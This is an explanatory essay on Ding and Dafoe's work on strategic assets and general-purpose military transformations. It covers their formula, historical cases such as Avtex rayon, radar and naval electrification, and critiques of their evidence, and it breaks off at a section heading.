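# Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on Strategic Assets and General-Purpose Military Transformations

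## The two papers and the economics they start from

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, scholars of international politics, have written two papers together on how technology affects the power of states. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021) is about which goods and technologies a country's leaders should look after themselves and which they can safely leave to companies and generals. *Engines of Power* (2023) is about how one class of technologies, with electricity as the standard example, changes what armed forces can do. In both papers, they apply their argument to artificial intelligence (AI) and borrow their main ideas from economics.

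Ding and Dafoe began this work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe directed the group, and Ding was a researcher there while working on a doctorate. They posted a first version of *The Logic of Strategic Assets* in January 2020, and *Security Studies* published the paper in June 2021. That month they also posted a preprint of *Engines of Power*. The *European Journal of International Security* accepted the final text on 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so both papers were written before the chatbot boom. When the journal published *Engines of Power* in February 2023, Ding was an assistant professor at George Washington University and Dafoe was head of long-term strategy and governance at the AI laboratory DeepMind.

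The earlier paper, *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, responds to the lack of an agreed meaning for the word "strategic". A government that calls a mineral, a chip or an industry strategic tends to give it money and the attention of senior people, so anyone with a project to fund has a reason to use the label. In the 2020 version, Ding and Dafoe complain of confused analysis, poor rules of thumb and people who use the label to push their own agendas. Under the test they propose, an asset is strategic when it has an important externality (a side effect on others) that helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals, because firms and individual military services will not handle such an asset well on their own. In the published abstract, they offer the test as a shared vocabulary for these debates and say that it cannot settle them.

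*Engines of Power* addresses a different problem. Writers on AI and war often compare AI with electricity, but hardly anyone had studied what electricity did to armies and navies. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), called AI "much more akin to the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon". Yet research on military innovation dealt mostly with single weapons and platforms, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. Ding and Dafoe point to a review by Horowitz and Shira Pindyck that gathered 60 cases of military innovation from 73 books and articles and did not mention electricity. They also searched the journal archive JSTOR in April 2020 for "general purpose technology", the economists' term for inventions like electricity. Of the 365 articles they found, 262 were in economics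 and only 33 in political science and international relations combined. The imbalance is large, although a search for one phrase will miss people who studied the same thing under another name, and work on "revolutions in military affairs" overlaps with the subject.

### Externalities in markets and in armed forces

An externality is a benefit or cost of an activity that falls on others, so whoever decides on the activity does too little or too much of it. Suppose the owner of a café on a dark side street is thinking of paying £1,000 a year for outdoor lighting. The lights would bring the café £800 in evening trade and the two shops next door another £500 between them. Together, the three businesses would gain £300. But the café would lose £200, so the owner, who considers only the café's accounts, doesn't install the lights.

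Research works in much the same way. A company keeps adding to its research budget until the last pound spent brings it just one pound back. Competitors who copy the results also gain, as do customers who find uses for the product that its makers never thought of, but the company receives none of those gains. If *b* is the company's own gain from one more pound of research and *e* is everyone else's, the company stops when *b* has fallen to 1. Society would benefit most if the company continued until *b* + *e* had fallen to 1, which means spending more when *e* is positive. Pollution makes *e* negative, so a company does too much of the activity that causes it.

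An externality like this does not always require government action. The two shops could offer to share the lighting bill. A landlord who owned all three premises and took a cut of their sales would put up the lights without being asked. Externalities cause harm when the people who gain cannot easily strike a bargain and no single owner shares in all the gains.

In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe extend the idea from companies to armed forces. For example, a navy deciding how much to spend on radar research will count the ships that better radar might save. An air force could use the same research to find enemy bombers, but the navy doesn't budget for that benefit, and its admirals aren't promoted for it. So the navy spends less on radar than would be best for the country as a whole. This can happen even when everyone involved is sincerely trying to win the same war.

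Ding and Dafoe observe in *Engines of Power* that the parts of a military nominally share a mission and draw their money from one main source. Someone above the services can therefore correct what each of them neglects. This economic case for involving the top of the state is narrower than it may look, because oil or steel can be vital to a country and still need no special attention from its leaders if the companies that sell it and the services that buy it already have good reasons to provide enough.

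### What makes a technology general-purpose

Some inventions produce far larger externalities than others. Economists call the extreme cases general-purpose technologies, and the usual criteria for them go back to a 1995 article by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. They called such technologies "engines of growth", a phrase that the title *Engines of Power* echoes.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, supports a whole field of research that keeps improving it for decades. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau, restating the 1995 criteria, add that its cost to users should keep falling as it improves.

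A general-purpose technology is also pervasive, which Ding and Dafoe take to mean that many industries and people must use it, and for many different purposes. Screws meet only the first condition, because nearly every industry uses them but always to fasten things together. Computers meet both, since they are widely used to do things as different as storing records, calculating statistics and playing films.

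The remaining criterion is strong complementarities, meaning that most of the technology's benefit depends on matching changes in other technologies. This distinguishes such a technology from an input that has merely become cheaper. If the price of coal halves, a mill can save money while burning coal exactly as before, but a mill that buys electric motors and changes nothing else benefits very little.

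Governments call a technology "dual-use" if it has both commercial and military applications. Every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. Ding and Dafoe give the aircraft engine as an example. Engineers have improved it for a century, and air forces gained a great deal by reorganising themselves around what aircraft could do, but it has few uses beyond propelling aircraft. As a rough check, Ding and Dafoe note that people speak of the electrification or computerisation of an army but have no such word for aircraft engines.

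The check is a symptom of breadth and would make a poor definition. Ding and Dafoe concede that the boundary is fuzzy and that technologies lie along a spectrum. The economist Vernon Ruttan counted aircraft among the general-purpose technologies, but Ding and Dafoe cite Alexander Field's 2008 survey of scholars' lists, none of which included aircraft. Almost all of the lists included the steam engine, electricity, and information and communications technology. Scholars therefore largely agree on the core examples but not on borderline ones, and they agree most easily about technologies whose effects historians can already look back on.

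### Why the gains come late

Because so much of the benefit depends on changes elsewhere, it takes a long time to arrive. The best-known case is the American factory.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, which drove the machines through belts. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* divides the switch to electric power, between 1880 and 1930, into three stages. Owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft. Later they sorted the machines into groups, each with its own shorter shaft and smaller motor. Finally they gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts.

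Replacing a factory's steam engine with one big motor saved hardly any energy. The large gains in productivity came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of in rows along a shaft. That made standardised workflows and mass production much easier. The gains also required better machine tools, and steam turbines that let utilities generate power centrally and sell it. A factory owner could buy a motor in 1885, but most of the equipment, power supply and working methods that would make it worth having did not exist yet.

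Around 1900, steam engines still provided about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, such motors made up about 78 percent of the total (Devine 1983).

Ding and Dafoe say that American electrification took off only in the 1920s, four decades after major advances such as the light bulb and the dynamo (the machine that turns motion into electric current). Devine, describing much the same history, calls it perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use. Both descriptions are fair, since the switch was quick by the standards of energy systems but slow for anyone who had expected the dynamo to transform industry within a few years. The length of the delay also depends on what one counts. Motors were already dominant by 1920 on Devine's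 measure of capacity, so the 1920s date fits the surge in productivity better than the spread of motors.

Economists later faced the same puzzle with computers. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, and the mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. Paul David replied in 1990 by comparing the computer to the dynamo. He argued that offices, like factories around 1900, had installed the new machines but still worked in the old way. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the other main explanations, starting with the possibility that computers were not "everywhere" in an economic sense, since they made up a fairly small share of output and of the capital stock. Productivity growth did eventually pick up, and Ding and Dafoe side with David.

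During a long lag, a technology looks just like a failure. Jovanovic and Rousseau report that the economist Robert Gordon judged that information technology did not measure up to electricity at all, whereas they found the two eras similar. In a later chapter on AI, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that optimism about a new technology and disappointing figures can both be right at once, because the figures measure past performance while the optimism is about the future. This is sensible, but it doesn't help predict which disappointing technologies will eventually succeed. The lag is also not fixed at four decades, since Ding and Dafoe mention evidence from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that it has become shorter from one general-purpose technology to the next.

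Economists call the spread of a technology through an economy diffusion, and Ding and Dafoe apply the term to armed forces as well. The same invention can spread much faster in some uses than in others. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, developed the transistor largely for telecommunications. Hearing aids and computers contained transistors within ten years, but the telephone network took much longer to adopt them.

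Countries also differ in how widely they adopt new technologies. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005, although both countries were rich and personal computers had existed for decades. In the preprint, they attribute much of the American advantage in computing to universities that adapted quickly to the demand for new skills, and to engineering professions that carried know-how from one industry to another. Ding has since made the spread of technology the centre of his work. On *Research*, the publications page of his website, he describes a 2024 book on the industrial revolutions in which he argues that great powers rise more by spreading new technologies through the whole economy than by inventing them first.

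### From spillovers to military power

The economics of externalities helps explain why companies may invest too little in general-purpose technologies. A company that builds a better electric motor earns money by selling it. The toolmaker who redesigns a lathe around the motor and the factory that rearranges its floor also profit, and their improvements make the next motor more valuable. None of them is paid for the full value of what they contribute, so they all have reason to invest too little in improvements.

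In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe distinguish three ways for an asset to be strategic, which they call the cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics. They attribute AI's strategic value mainly to its broad spillovers to other sectors, which they expect to take decades to work through the economy. They leave open how a technology of this kind reaches the armed forces, and whose armed forces gain most from it.

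*Engines of Power* takes up that question. Ding and Dafoe treat the branches and divisions of a military as an economist would treat industries, each adopting the new technology at its own pace. They call the result a general-purpose military transformation, a change in military effectiveness that is broad, delayed and partly indirect. They acknowledge that the analogy with industries has weaknesses, since military units do not compete in a market and military effectiveness is much harder to measure than productivity.

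The answer also matters for the earlier paper, because spillovers can cross borders. If a general-purpose technology spreads quickly from leading to lagging states and narrows the gaps between them, as Horowitz and the political scientist Daniel Drezner have suggested, it may bring enormous benefits without giving any country an edge over its rivals. It would then be far less strategic by Ding and Dafoe's test than its importance suggests. So to argue that AI is strategic because of its broad spillovers, they have to explain why a good part of the gain stays at home. Their explanation in *Engines of Power* is that armed forces get the most from such a technology when they can draw on civilian companies, skilled workers and infrastructure that already use it well, and a lagging state cannot import all of that along with the machines.

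## When is an asset strategic?

In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe put their test into a short formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how much the asset matters to a country's economy or armed forces. Externality is the size of its side effect on others. Nationalization is how far that side effect stays with one nation and so helps or harms it relative to its rivals. The term does not mean state ownership here.

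The factors multiply because an asset needs all three to be strategic. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, a new vaccine technology might score 0.9 for importance, 0.9 for externality and only 0.1 for nationalization, since every country would share the benefit. Its product is 0.081. A machine part that scores 0.5 on each factor has a higher product, 0.125. Adding the scores would rank the vaccine first (1.9 against 1.5), even though hardly any of its large externality gives one country an advantage over others.

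The multiplication is easier to see with sums of money. Suppose a component is worth £10 billion a year, 40 percent of this value goes to people its makers and buyers don't take into account, and three quarters of that share gives the country an advantage over its rivals. The product, £3 billion, is the national advantage that nobody below the top of the state has a reason to look after. Ding and Dafoe don't use these units for their factors, but this is a natural way to read them.

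Much of what armies buy scores highly only on importance. A machine gun can decide a battle, but the army that buys it gets nearly all the benefit, so its generals already have good reason to buy enough. Steel goes into almost everything a country builds, and steelmakers earn money by supplying it. Ding and Dafoe class both as important assets without a significant externality. This classification depends on time and place, and steel might be classed differently in a country that got all of it from a hostile neighbour.

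ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, falls short on nationalization. No company would pay for fusion research on that scale, and cheap fusion power would benefit nearly everyone. But the project's members, including China, Russia and the United States, share the results. Aircraft engines are not a general-purpose technology, but they are strategic because they score well on all three factors. Airlines and air forces depend on them, the knowledge behind them benefits others besides the company that paid for it, and that knowledge is very hard for foreigners to copy.

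### Three older meanings of the word

Ding and Dafoe distinguish their concept from three older ones, of which military usefulness is the most familiar. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept lists of strategic goods that companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc, and they argued for decades about what belonged on them. Military usefulness is too broad a test because almost anything helps an army a little. According to a well-known story, Nikita Khrushchev joked that buttons were a strategic good, because a soldier without them would have to hold up his trousers. Buttons may well be useful in war, but manufacturers will make enough of them without government direction.

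Other writers call an asset strategic when it has few substitutes. This criterion identifies real vulnerabilities, although people often underestimate how many substitutes exist. In 1943, American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, hoping to cripple German arms production, but German manufacturers got by on stocks and redesigned their machines to need fewer bearings. The criterion leaves out assets that matter because of what a country could gain from them. A government that neglects radar research loses something even if no other country can cut off its supply.

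Strategic trade theory, which economists developed in the 1980s, comes closest to Ding and Dafoe's idea. Suppose the world market has room for only one profitable maker of a large airliner. A company that builds alone will earn £10 billion, but if two companies build, each will lose £1 billion. If a government promises its own company £2 billion to build, building is worthwhile whatever the foreign competitor does. The competitor therefore stays out, and the country gains £10 billion in profits that might have gone abroad. The theory explains why a government might care who wins a market with few producers, but it mainly concerns national income. It barely covers wartime supply or a navy's neglect of work that would benefit an air force.

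Official definitions still mix these ideas. *Critical Technology*, from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, collects ten definitions of the term in its title, which is closely related to "strategic asset". Australia's definition covers technologies that can affect the country's prosperity, security or social cohesion, which excludes very little. The one from the European Commission's defence department starts with dependence on foreign suppliers. In 1994, the RAND researchers Bimber and Popper proposed that a critical technology is either a bottleneck in a particular application or a generic technology with many uses. These alternatives resemble two of the three logics that Ding and Dafoe later described.

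### Three sources of strategic value

Ding and Dafoe use their three logics to explain where a rivalrous externality comes from, which the formula does not specify. More than one logic can apply to the same asset.

Under the cumulative-strategic logic, early or large producers build up advantages that keep others out. A company that has made thousands of jet engines knows which parts crack and why, and it can spread the cost of its test equipment over all those sales. A newcomer must spend money for years on engines that are worse and more expensive. Stealth aircraft are another example. The United States brought its first, the F-117, into service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, followed only in 2017. Much of the necessary knowledge lies in the habits of engineers and suppliers, which makes it hard to acquire through espionage.

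The large profits from a head start give a company a reason to invest, but there is still an externality because the company doesn't consider the nation's gain beyond those profits. That gain may include skilled workers whom other domestic firms later hire, or a better chance of winning a war. A company thinking of leaving the business also has little reason to consider how hard it would be for its country to start again. High barriers to entry make underinvestment or exit difficult to reverse, and they keep much of the gain at home.

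The infrastructure-strategic logic applies when an asset benefits many other sectors or services and its makers capture only part of the gain. Ding and Dafoe's example is radar. Germany developed it early, with the navy sponsoring much of the first work, but failed to share it properly between the services. Britain built radar into a system of air defence, and by 1940 it was benefiting greatly from equipment no better than Germany's. Stations along the coast reported approaching aircraft to a headquarters, which compared the reports and passed them to the commanders who sent up fighters.

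Britain and Germany also expected different wars, so comparing them isn't a clean test of the logic. Britain feared bombers above all, which gave it an obvious reason to organise its radar around air defence. Germany planned to attack, and its leaders might have put less effort into a defensive system even if the navy and air force had shared everything. Still, the case shows that an invention's benefit can depend on organisations that did not fund it.

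Under the dependency-strategic logic, a strategic asset is essential, has few substitutes and could be cut off. Before the First World War, Germany imported large amounts of nitrates from Chile for fertiliser and explosives. German importers bought wherever nitrates were cheapest. Stockpiling two years' supply would have cost them money every year, while most of the benefit in a war would have gone to the army and to everyone who needed bread. The British blockade stopped the shipments after war broke out in 1914. British buyers could still get nitrates from Chile, so the shortage hurt Germany relative to its enemies.

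The German company BASF had opened a plant in 1913 that made ammonia using nitrogen from the air, and chemists could turn ammonia into nitrates. The plant was far too small to replace nitrate imports from Chile, but BASF expanded production during the war with government backing. Chilean nitrates were therefore much less strategic for Germany in 1918 than in 1914, which shows that a list of strategic assets can go out of date within a few years.

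### Oil and Churchill's navy

Ding and Dafoe use oil as an example of an asset that combines the logics. Companies must invest enormous sums to find, refine and ship it, which favours those that are already large. Cheap oil helps almost every industry that moves goods or people. Because much of the world's supply comes from a few regions, producers can cut off supplies to put pressure on buyers, as Arab states did in 1973 when they stopped selling oil to the United States and other countries that supported Israel.

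The logics can also conflict. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, had to decide whether its new battleships should burn coal or oil. Oil-fired ships were faster, could travel further without refuelling and needed fewer men to feed the boilers. But Britain had plenty of excellent coal in Wales and almost no oil. Switching to oil would therefore benefit the whole fleet but make it depend on imported fuel.

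Churchill chose oil and tried to reduce the risk afterwards. In 1914 the British government bought a majority share in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, and Churchill also wanted supplies from several parts of the world, so that no single failure could stop the fleet. If oil had scored highly on the formula, ministers would have known that its supply needed their attention, but to choose between the fuels they would still have had to weigh faster ships against the danger of running out.

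### What Americans got wrong about Japan

In the late 1980s, many American officials feared that Japan was overtaking the United States in technology. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Holding the Edge* (1989), a report for Congress on defence technology, warned that foreign companies had made "deep inroads into high-technology markets". Ding and Dafoe examine the US-Japan rivalry of the 1980s and 1990s for false positives, which are assets that Americans treated as strategic without good reason, and false negatives, which are strategic assets that they overlooked.

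One false positive came from American trade figures that showed a deficit in "high-tech" goods, which alarmed people who thought of such goods as strategic. The figures counted everything sold by research-heavy industries as high-tech, including ordinary products. When statisticians counted advanced products instead of whole industries, the deficit became a surplus. Even a real deficit would have been weak evidence of danger, since a product can require a lot of research without having any important externality.

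Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, are the other example. In 1986 the Reagan administration negotiated limits on machine tool imports, partly because American arms makers needed the tools. Protecting the most advanced, computer-controlled tools might have passed Ding and Dafoe's test. But the limits covered broad categories such as lathes and milling machines, including simple ones that many companies could supply. The policy was meant to strengthen American industry, but it made machine tools more expensive for every American factory that wanted to buy them.

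Few people in Washington were thinking about rayon, although Avtex Fibers, in Front Royal, Virginia, was the only maker of a rayon yarn that manufacturers turned into heat-resistant carbon fibre for the rocket boosters of the space shuttle and some military missiles. According to *Assessing Industrial Capabilities for Carbon Fiber Production* (1999), this fibre had hardly any uses beyond rocket nozzles, heat shields and the nose tips of vehicles re-entering the atmosphere. The market was therefore small, and no company was eager to become a second supplier.

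Avtex closed on 3 November 1988, after financial and environmental problems, and put 1,300 people out of work. The closure set off an immediate search for other ways to keep up production, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Avtex Defense Supply Firm Stops Operations*. Days later, the newspaper reported in *Avtex, Maker of Fiber for Shuttle, to Reopen Plant* that aerospace companies, encouraged by NASA and the Defense Department, had agreed to long-term contracts that would let the plant return to full production.

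This is close to a textbook externality. All the rocket makers depended on Avtex, but a company that paid to keep it going would also have been paying for its competitors' supply. They were able to strike a bargain once the government pushed them. The government had only needed to notice the problem sooner, not to own the plant or protect a whole industry.

The rescue ended in the autumn of 1989, when Avtex shut the plant after Virginia's water authority revoked its discharge permit. The company was the state's largest single corporate polluter, according to the Roanoke Times' *Avtex Seeks Bankruptcy Protection*. The factory therefore produced both an underrated benefit for national defence and an underrated harm for people living nearby. The formula covers only the benefit, because pollution in a Virginia valley gives no rival country a significant advantage. A government that acted on the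 strategic score alone would have kept the plant open.

NASA's next supplier of rayon yarn, North American Rayon, also stopped making it in September 1997. Engineers began screening replacements in February 1999 and evaluated twelve fibres, while the shuttle programme relied on a stockpile that it expected to last until the summer of 2005. Kroll and Ferrante (2024) argue in *Redefining Criticality in a Changing World* that dependency matters less for technologies than for raw materials, because an embargo can stop a shipment but cannot hold back knowledge forever, and innovators can usually find an alternative. They are probably right about knowledge, but their argument is less reassuring about a product, such as this yarn, that engineers must test for years before they use it in a rocket.

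The remaining false negative is military software. Ding and Dafoe report that Pentagon programmers were using some 400 programming languages and variants. Each project could choose the language that suited it, but the military as a whole had trouble reusing code, moving programmers between projects and connecting systems. A common language would have helped everyone a little, but no single project enough to justify the effort. "Overlooked" is a little strong, because officials had seen the problem but not yet solved it. The Defense Department had started work on a common language, Ada, in the 1970s and was requiring it for many projects by the late 1980s.

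### Objections to the definition

The Japanese case makes the framework look useful, but Ding and Dafoe also use it to decide which labels were mistakes. Someone who thinks a country needs a broad machine-tool industry would count the 1986 limits as a success or a reasonable gamble, and nothing in the formula would prove that person wrong. Ding and Dafoe say the case illustrates their argument but does not prove it. Avtex is their best example because a reader can recognise the failure without accepting their theory. The only supplier closed, and the government had to find a way to reopen it within days.

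A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure the three factors. In the invented example above, the machine part scored 0.125 and the vaccine technology 0.081. Suppose a second analyst agrees that the vaccine has the lower score for nationalization but gives it 0.3 instead of 0.1. The vaccine's total rises to 0.243, well above the machine part's. The two analysts agree on which asset scores higher on each factor but disagree about which is more strategic. Without a common scale, the formula gives a firm ranking only when one asset scores at least as high as the other on all three factors and higher on at least one. It can also rule out any asset that scores zero on a factor.

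Kroll and Ferrante see a similar problem in the expert panels that governments often use to choose critical technologies. The experts' judgements are subjective, and interested industries can capture the process. Kroll and Ferrante propose using patents to measure how much a technology enables others, how closely it connects with a country's existing knowledge and how fast it is growing. These measures are harder to skew towards an agenda, but they largely miss dependency. A count of patents, for example, would probably not have drawn attention to a struggling rayon factory.

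In a 2024 report, ECCRI, a European research group on cyber conflict, used the original formula to assess six fields of digital technology, and added properties of its own to the three factors. This suggests that analysts can use the formula to organise a discussion, although they may want more than it offers. Ding and Dafoe present the framework as a vocabulary for debates, so by their standard this use of it is a success.

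Nuclear weapons can score low by this definition, even though they are obviously important and give their owners an advantage over rivals. Presidents and prime ministers already watch them closely, so there may be little left for individual services to neglect. A low score makes sense as a measure of how much more attention an asset needs, but not of how much it should get in total, since a government that used it that way would stop looking after its nuclear weapons because they were already well looked after. Anyone using the formula needs to decide which of the two they want to measure.

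Dangers that all nations share also score near zero. A laboratory accident that started a pandemic could kill people everywhere, and the company running the laboratory would bear only a tiny part of the harm. The externality would be huge, but it would not favour one country over another. Ding and Dafoe sensibly allow that such an asset may still merit government attention, so "not strategic" does not mean "safe to ignore". But this concession also weakens the link between the word "strategic" and the attention of a country's leaders, which was the reason for defining the word.

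Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a high score does not by itself justify industrial policy. An externality is a reason to expect companies or military services to make poor decisions, but governments make them too. Officials may back the wrong company or keep paying for a project after it has failed, and industries will lobby for protection whether or not they deserve it. The appropriate response also depends on the source of the externality. A stockpile or a second supplier might be enough for a vulnerable import, while a common standard might do more for military software than a subsidy would.

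## How general-purpose technologies change military power: the case of electricity

*Engines of Power* examines how a technology changes the armed forces that adopt it, which the formula for strategic assets does not cover. In it, Ding and Dafoe describe a general-purpose military transformation (GMT) as a change in military effectiveness, meaning how well armed forces turn their resources into fighting power. An army that becomes twice as strong by spending twice as much is no more effective in this sense.

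A GMT is broad because the technology has many separate military uses. Computers process large amounts of data, which helps an army choose targets, move supplies and break codes, and the total effect depends on all such uses together. Breadth also makes the effect hard to foresee. Engineers first used the steam engine only to pump water out of mines. In the late 1940s, a survey by the US Department of Commerce estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the whole country's needs.

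Part of the change is indirect, because a technology that makes the whole economy more productive lets a country build more and better weapons with the same labour and materials. The political scientist Michael Beckley, whom Ding and Dafoe cite, studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to have more effective forces. Few inventions raise productivity enough to have this effect. The economic historian Robert Fogel concluded that even the railways made no overwhelming difference to what the American economy could produce.

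The change is also slow because armed forces, like factory owners, have to retrain people and reorganise before they gain much. Ding and Dafoe treat a GMT as complete when the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses. They say electricity reached this point during the Second World War.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that armed forces gain most from a general-purpose technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industrial base in it, meaning companies, skilled workers and infrastructure. In the preprint, they call this the industrial dependency hypothesis. A military's traditions, budget or tactics may make one electrical device easier to adopt and another harder, but a shortage of electricians makes every electrical device harder to adopt. Civilians also have far more uses for electricity than soldiers do, so most improvements come from civilian industry.

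In Ding and Dafoe's account, a general-purpose military transformation reinforces the existing balance of power only if the countries with the strongest forces also have the strongest industries in the new technology. A weaker military power with a better electrical industry should catch up.

### The argument for a levelling effect

Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to narrow the gaps between countries. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that a technology's effects on world politics depend partly on how much the public sector drives its development. Few countries have space programmes because these need governments and a great deal of money. Private companies develop general-purpose technologies, usually at lower fixed cost, and Drezner expects these technologies to do more to narrow the gaps.

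Horowitz makes a similar argument about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, but only as one of two scenarios. In the first, companies continue to drive AI and armed forces can use much the same algorithms, so advances should spread quickly. In the second, the most important military systems, such as battle-management software, have no civilian counterpart and are hard to copy. Horowitz adds that only the wealthiest companies and countries might be able to afford the computing power needed for advanced algorithms, in which case AI could "help the rich get richer". Ding and Dafoe acknowledge this qualification in a footnote. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz argues more firmly that AI will have a levelling effect, partly because the relative cost of computing power had begun to fall.

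Ding and Dafoe agree with Horowitz more than it seems, since both sides distinguish having a technology from using it well. Ding and Dafoe do not consider an army to have adopted electricity just because it has bought a dynamo. European armies in the mid-nineteenth century all had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia's was the first to work out how to combine them.

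They differ over what holds the other armies back. Horowitz emphasises organisation and thinks leading militaries run the greatest risk. The Royal Navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier but used it mainly to spot targets for battleships. Ding and Dafoe emphasise civilian industry. If they are right, a leading power with strong industry can be slow to reorganise and still stay ahead.

### Two technologies and two countries

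Ding and Dafoe chose electricity because it is the standard example of a general-purpose technology and people often compare AI to it. To test the claim about industry, they compare Britain with Russia, which was a leading military power in 1914 but had a weak electrical industry.

Russia was also much poorer than Britain, and its army and navy had different traditions. Either difference might explain why Russia fell behind in military electrification. If so, Russia should have done badly with other new military technologies as well. Ding and Dafoe therefore add the submarine, which navies adopted in the same period and which changed naval warfare but had few uses besides attacking ships and scouting. Evidence that Russia did much better with submarines than with electricity would make its weak electrical industry a more likely explanation.

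### Death rays and searchlights

Many people in the late nineteenth century expected electric weapons to win wars. An 1889 publication described engines that would give soldiers electric shocks, and one from 1896 predicted rays of destruction. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* forecast that by 1950 guns would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow.

The rays never materialised, and armed forces instead used electricity to see, communicate and aim. Searchlights guarded harbours and forts against surprise attacks at night. Telephones and radio carried orders. On dreadnoughts, the new battleships of the years before the First World War, electrical range finders and communications allowed central control of the heavy guns, which let them hit targets much further away. Radio also let each side intercept the other's signals, and British radio intelligence tracked German submarines at sea.

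Experts were not much better at prediction than journalists. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and spent years promoting electricity in the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s, according to the preprint by Ding and Dafoe, the British Air Ministry was still worried about a German death ray and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate. He thought such a ray unlikely and was more interested in detecting things by radio, which became radar.

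This evidence shows that electricity had many military uses, but not how much they mattered. The naval historian Arthur Hezlet, one of the main sources for the case study, counted electric gun firing and lighting among the "minor uses" of electricity in warships, where it was only slightly better than the alternatives. Ding and Dafoe reply that the effect comes from many such improvements adding up. That is plausible, but they have no measure of the total.

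### Electricity in the arms factories

Ding and Dafoe illustrate the indirect gain with wartime mass production. Britain had 154 aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year four years later. American industry made more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electric motors on individual machines had made such production much easier, and governments understood how much it depended on electricity. During the First World War, the American War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial centres.

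Electrified factories clearly mattered, but it is hard to say how much electricity contributed to output. The United States also had an enormous economy and no enemy bombers overhead. Ding and Dafoe quote the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who credits victory partly to a 46 percent rise in American energy use between 1939 and 1944, but this figure includes all fuels, not just electricity. The aircraft totals also partly reflect how many resources America had, whereas effectiveness is how well a country uses them. A footnote in the preprint cites the economists Ristuccia and Solomou, who studied manufacturing in five industrial countries and questioned the productivity benefits of electrification. Ding and Dafoe counter with a newer study based on patents, which found a general boost.

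### Measuring the delay

Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphy by 1900, and navies first used it in wartime during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. By 1914, 26 years after Hertz's demonstration, naval use was widespread, and the Royal Navy had a patchy but global radio network. Air forces took longer. Some aircraft carried radios by the end of the First World War, but they worked very badly. Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radio equipment until 1938, fifty years after Hertz's demonstration, although aeroplanes did not exist for the first fifteen of those years.

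Some of the delay came from inside the armed forces. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. A captain out of sight of land had been free to make his own decisions, but radio let headquarters send him orders.

Ding and Dafoe contrast this with the quick spread of submarines, from the US Navy's *Holland* in 1900 to substantial fleets in the leading navies by 1913. But they count radio from a laboratory demonstration and submarines from a boat already in naval service. Counted from the first equipped fleet, naval radio took 14 years, against 13 for the submarine. In the paper's *Supplementary Appendix*, they mention an all-electric submarine built in 1886. Counting from that boat gives 27 years, slightly longer than the 26 for radio. They say they chose the late nineteenth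 century because submarine development was intensive then, which is reasonable, but the contrast in speed depends heavily on that choice.

The dates for guns have a worse problem, because electric firing came before the invention it is said to have needed. In their table of delays, Ding and Dafoe give the electric firing of guns as their other example and list the alternating-current induction motor of 1886 as its complementary innovation, the related invention it needed. Yet they also say that the British navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, more than a decade earlier. The navy did not need the motor, because the first firing circuits ran on a battery of copper and zinc plates separated by thick cloth soaked in vinegar, salt and water, as Maber describes in *Electrical Supply in Warships*. The induction motor is an odd choice for the later period too, since almost all British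 warships used direct current until after the Second World War.

The end point of the delay is also doubtful. By 1914, about half of the British battlefleet had director firing, a system for aiming and firing a ship's main guns together from one position. This was a far bigger change than setting off a gun with a battery. The delay is 28 years if it starts with the motor and more than 40 if it starts with the battery circuits. The longer figure measures the time between two different inventions rather than how slowly either spread, so it supports the theory less than it seems to. For armies, the example is the electrically powered minigun, which the United States bought in large numbers for the Vietnam War, after the electrical transformation had ended by Ding and Dafoe's own dating.

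Searchlights, which are missing from the table, spread quickly. MacLaren recounts in *Electrical Engineering in the Royal Navy* that the navy installed its first dynamo for a searchlight in 1875, and about 100 vessels had searchlights by around 1885. Captains could use them without giving up any authority, and the navy urgently needed them to spot torpedo boats. Maber reports that an early searchlight could pick out a black-painted boat at about half a mile, while the torpedoes of the time had an effective range of only about 400 yards.

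So military electrification was slow only where a device required people to reorganise, as radio did, or where nobody had yet invented the device. Radar is the best example of an important use that came very late. It depended on principles Hertz had discovered in 1888 but played no major part in war until the 1940s.

### Competing for electricians

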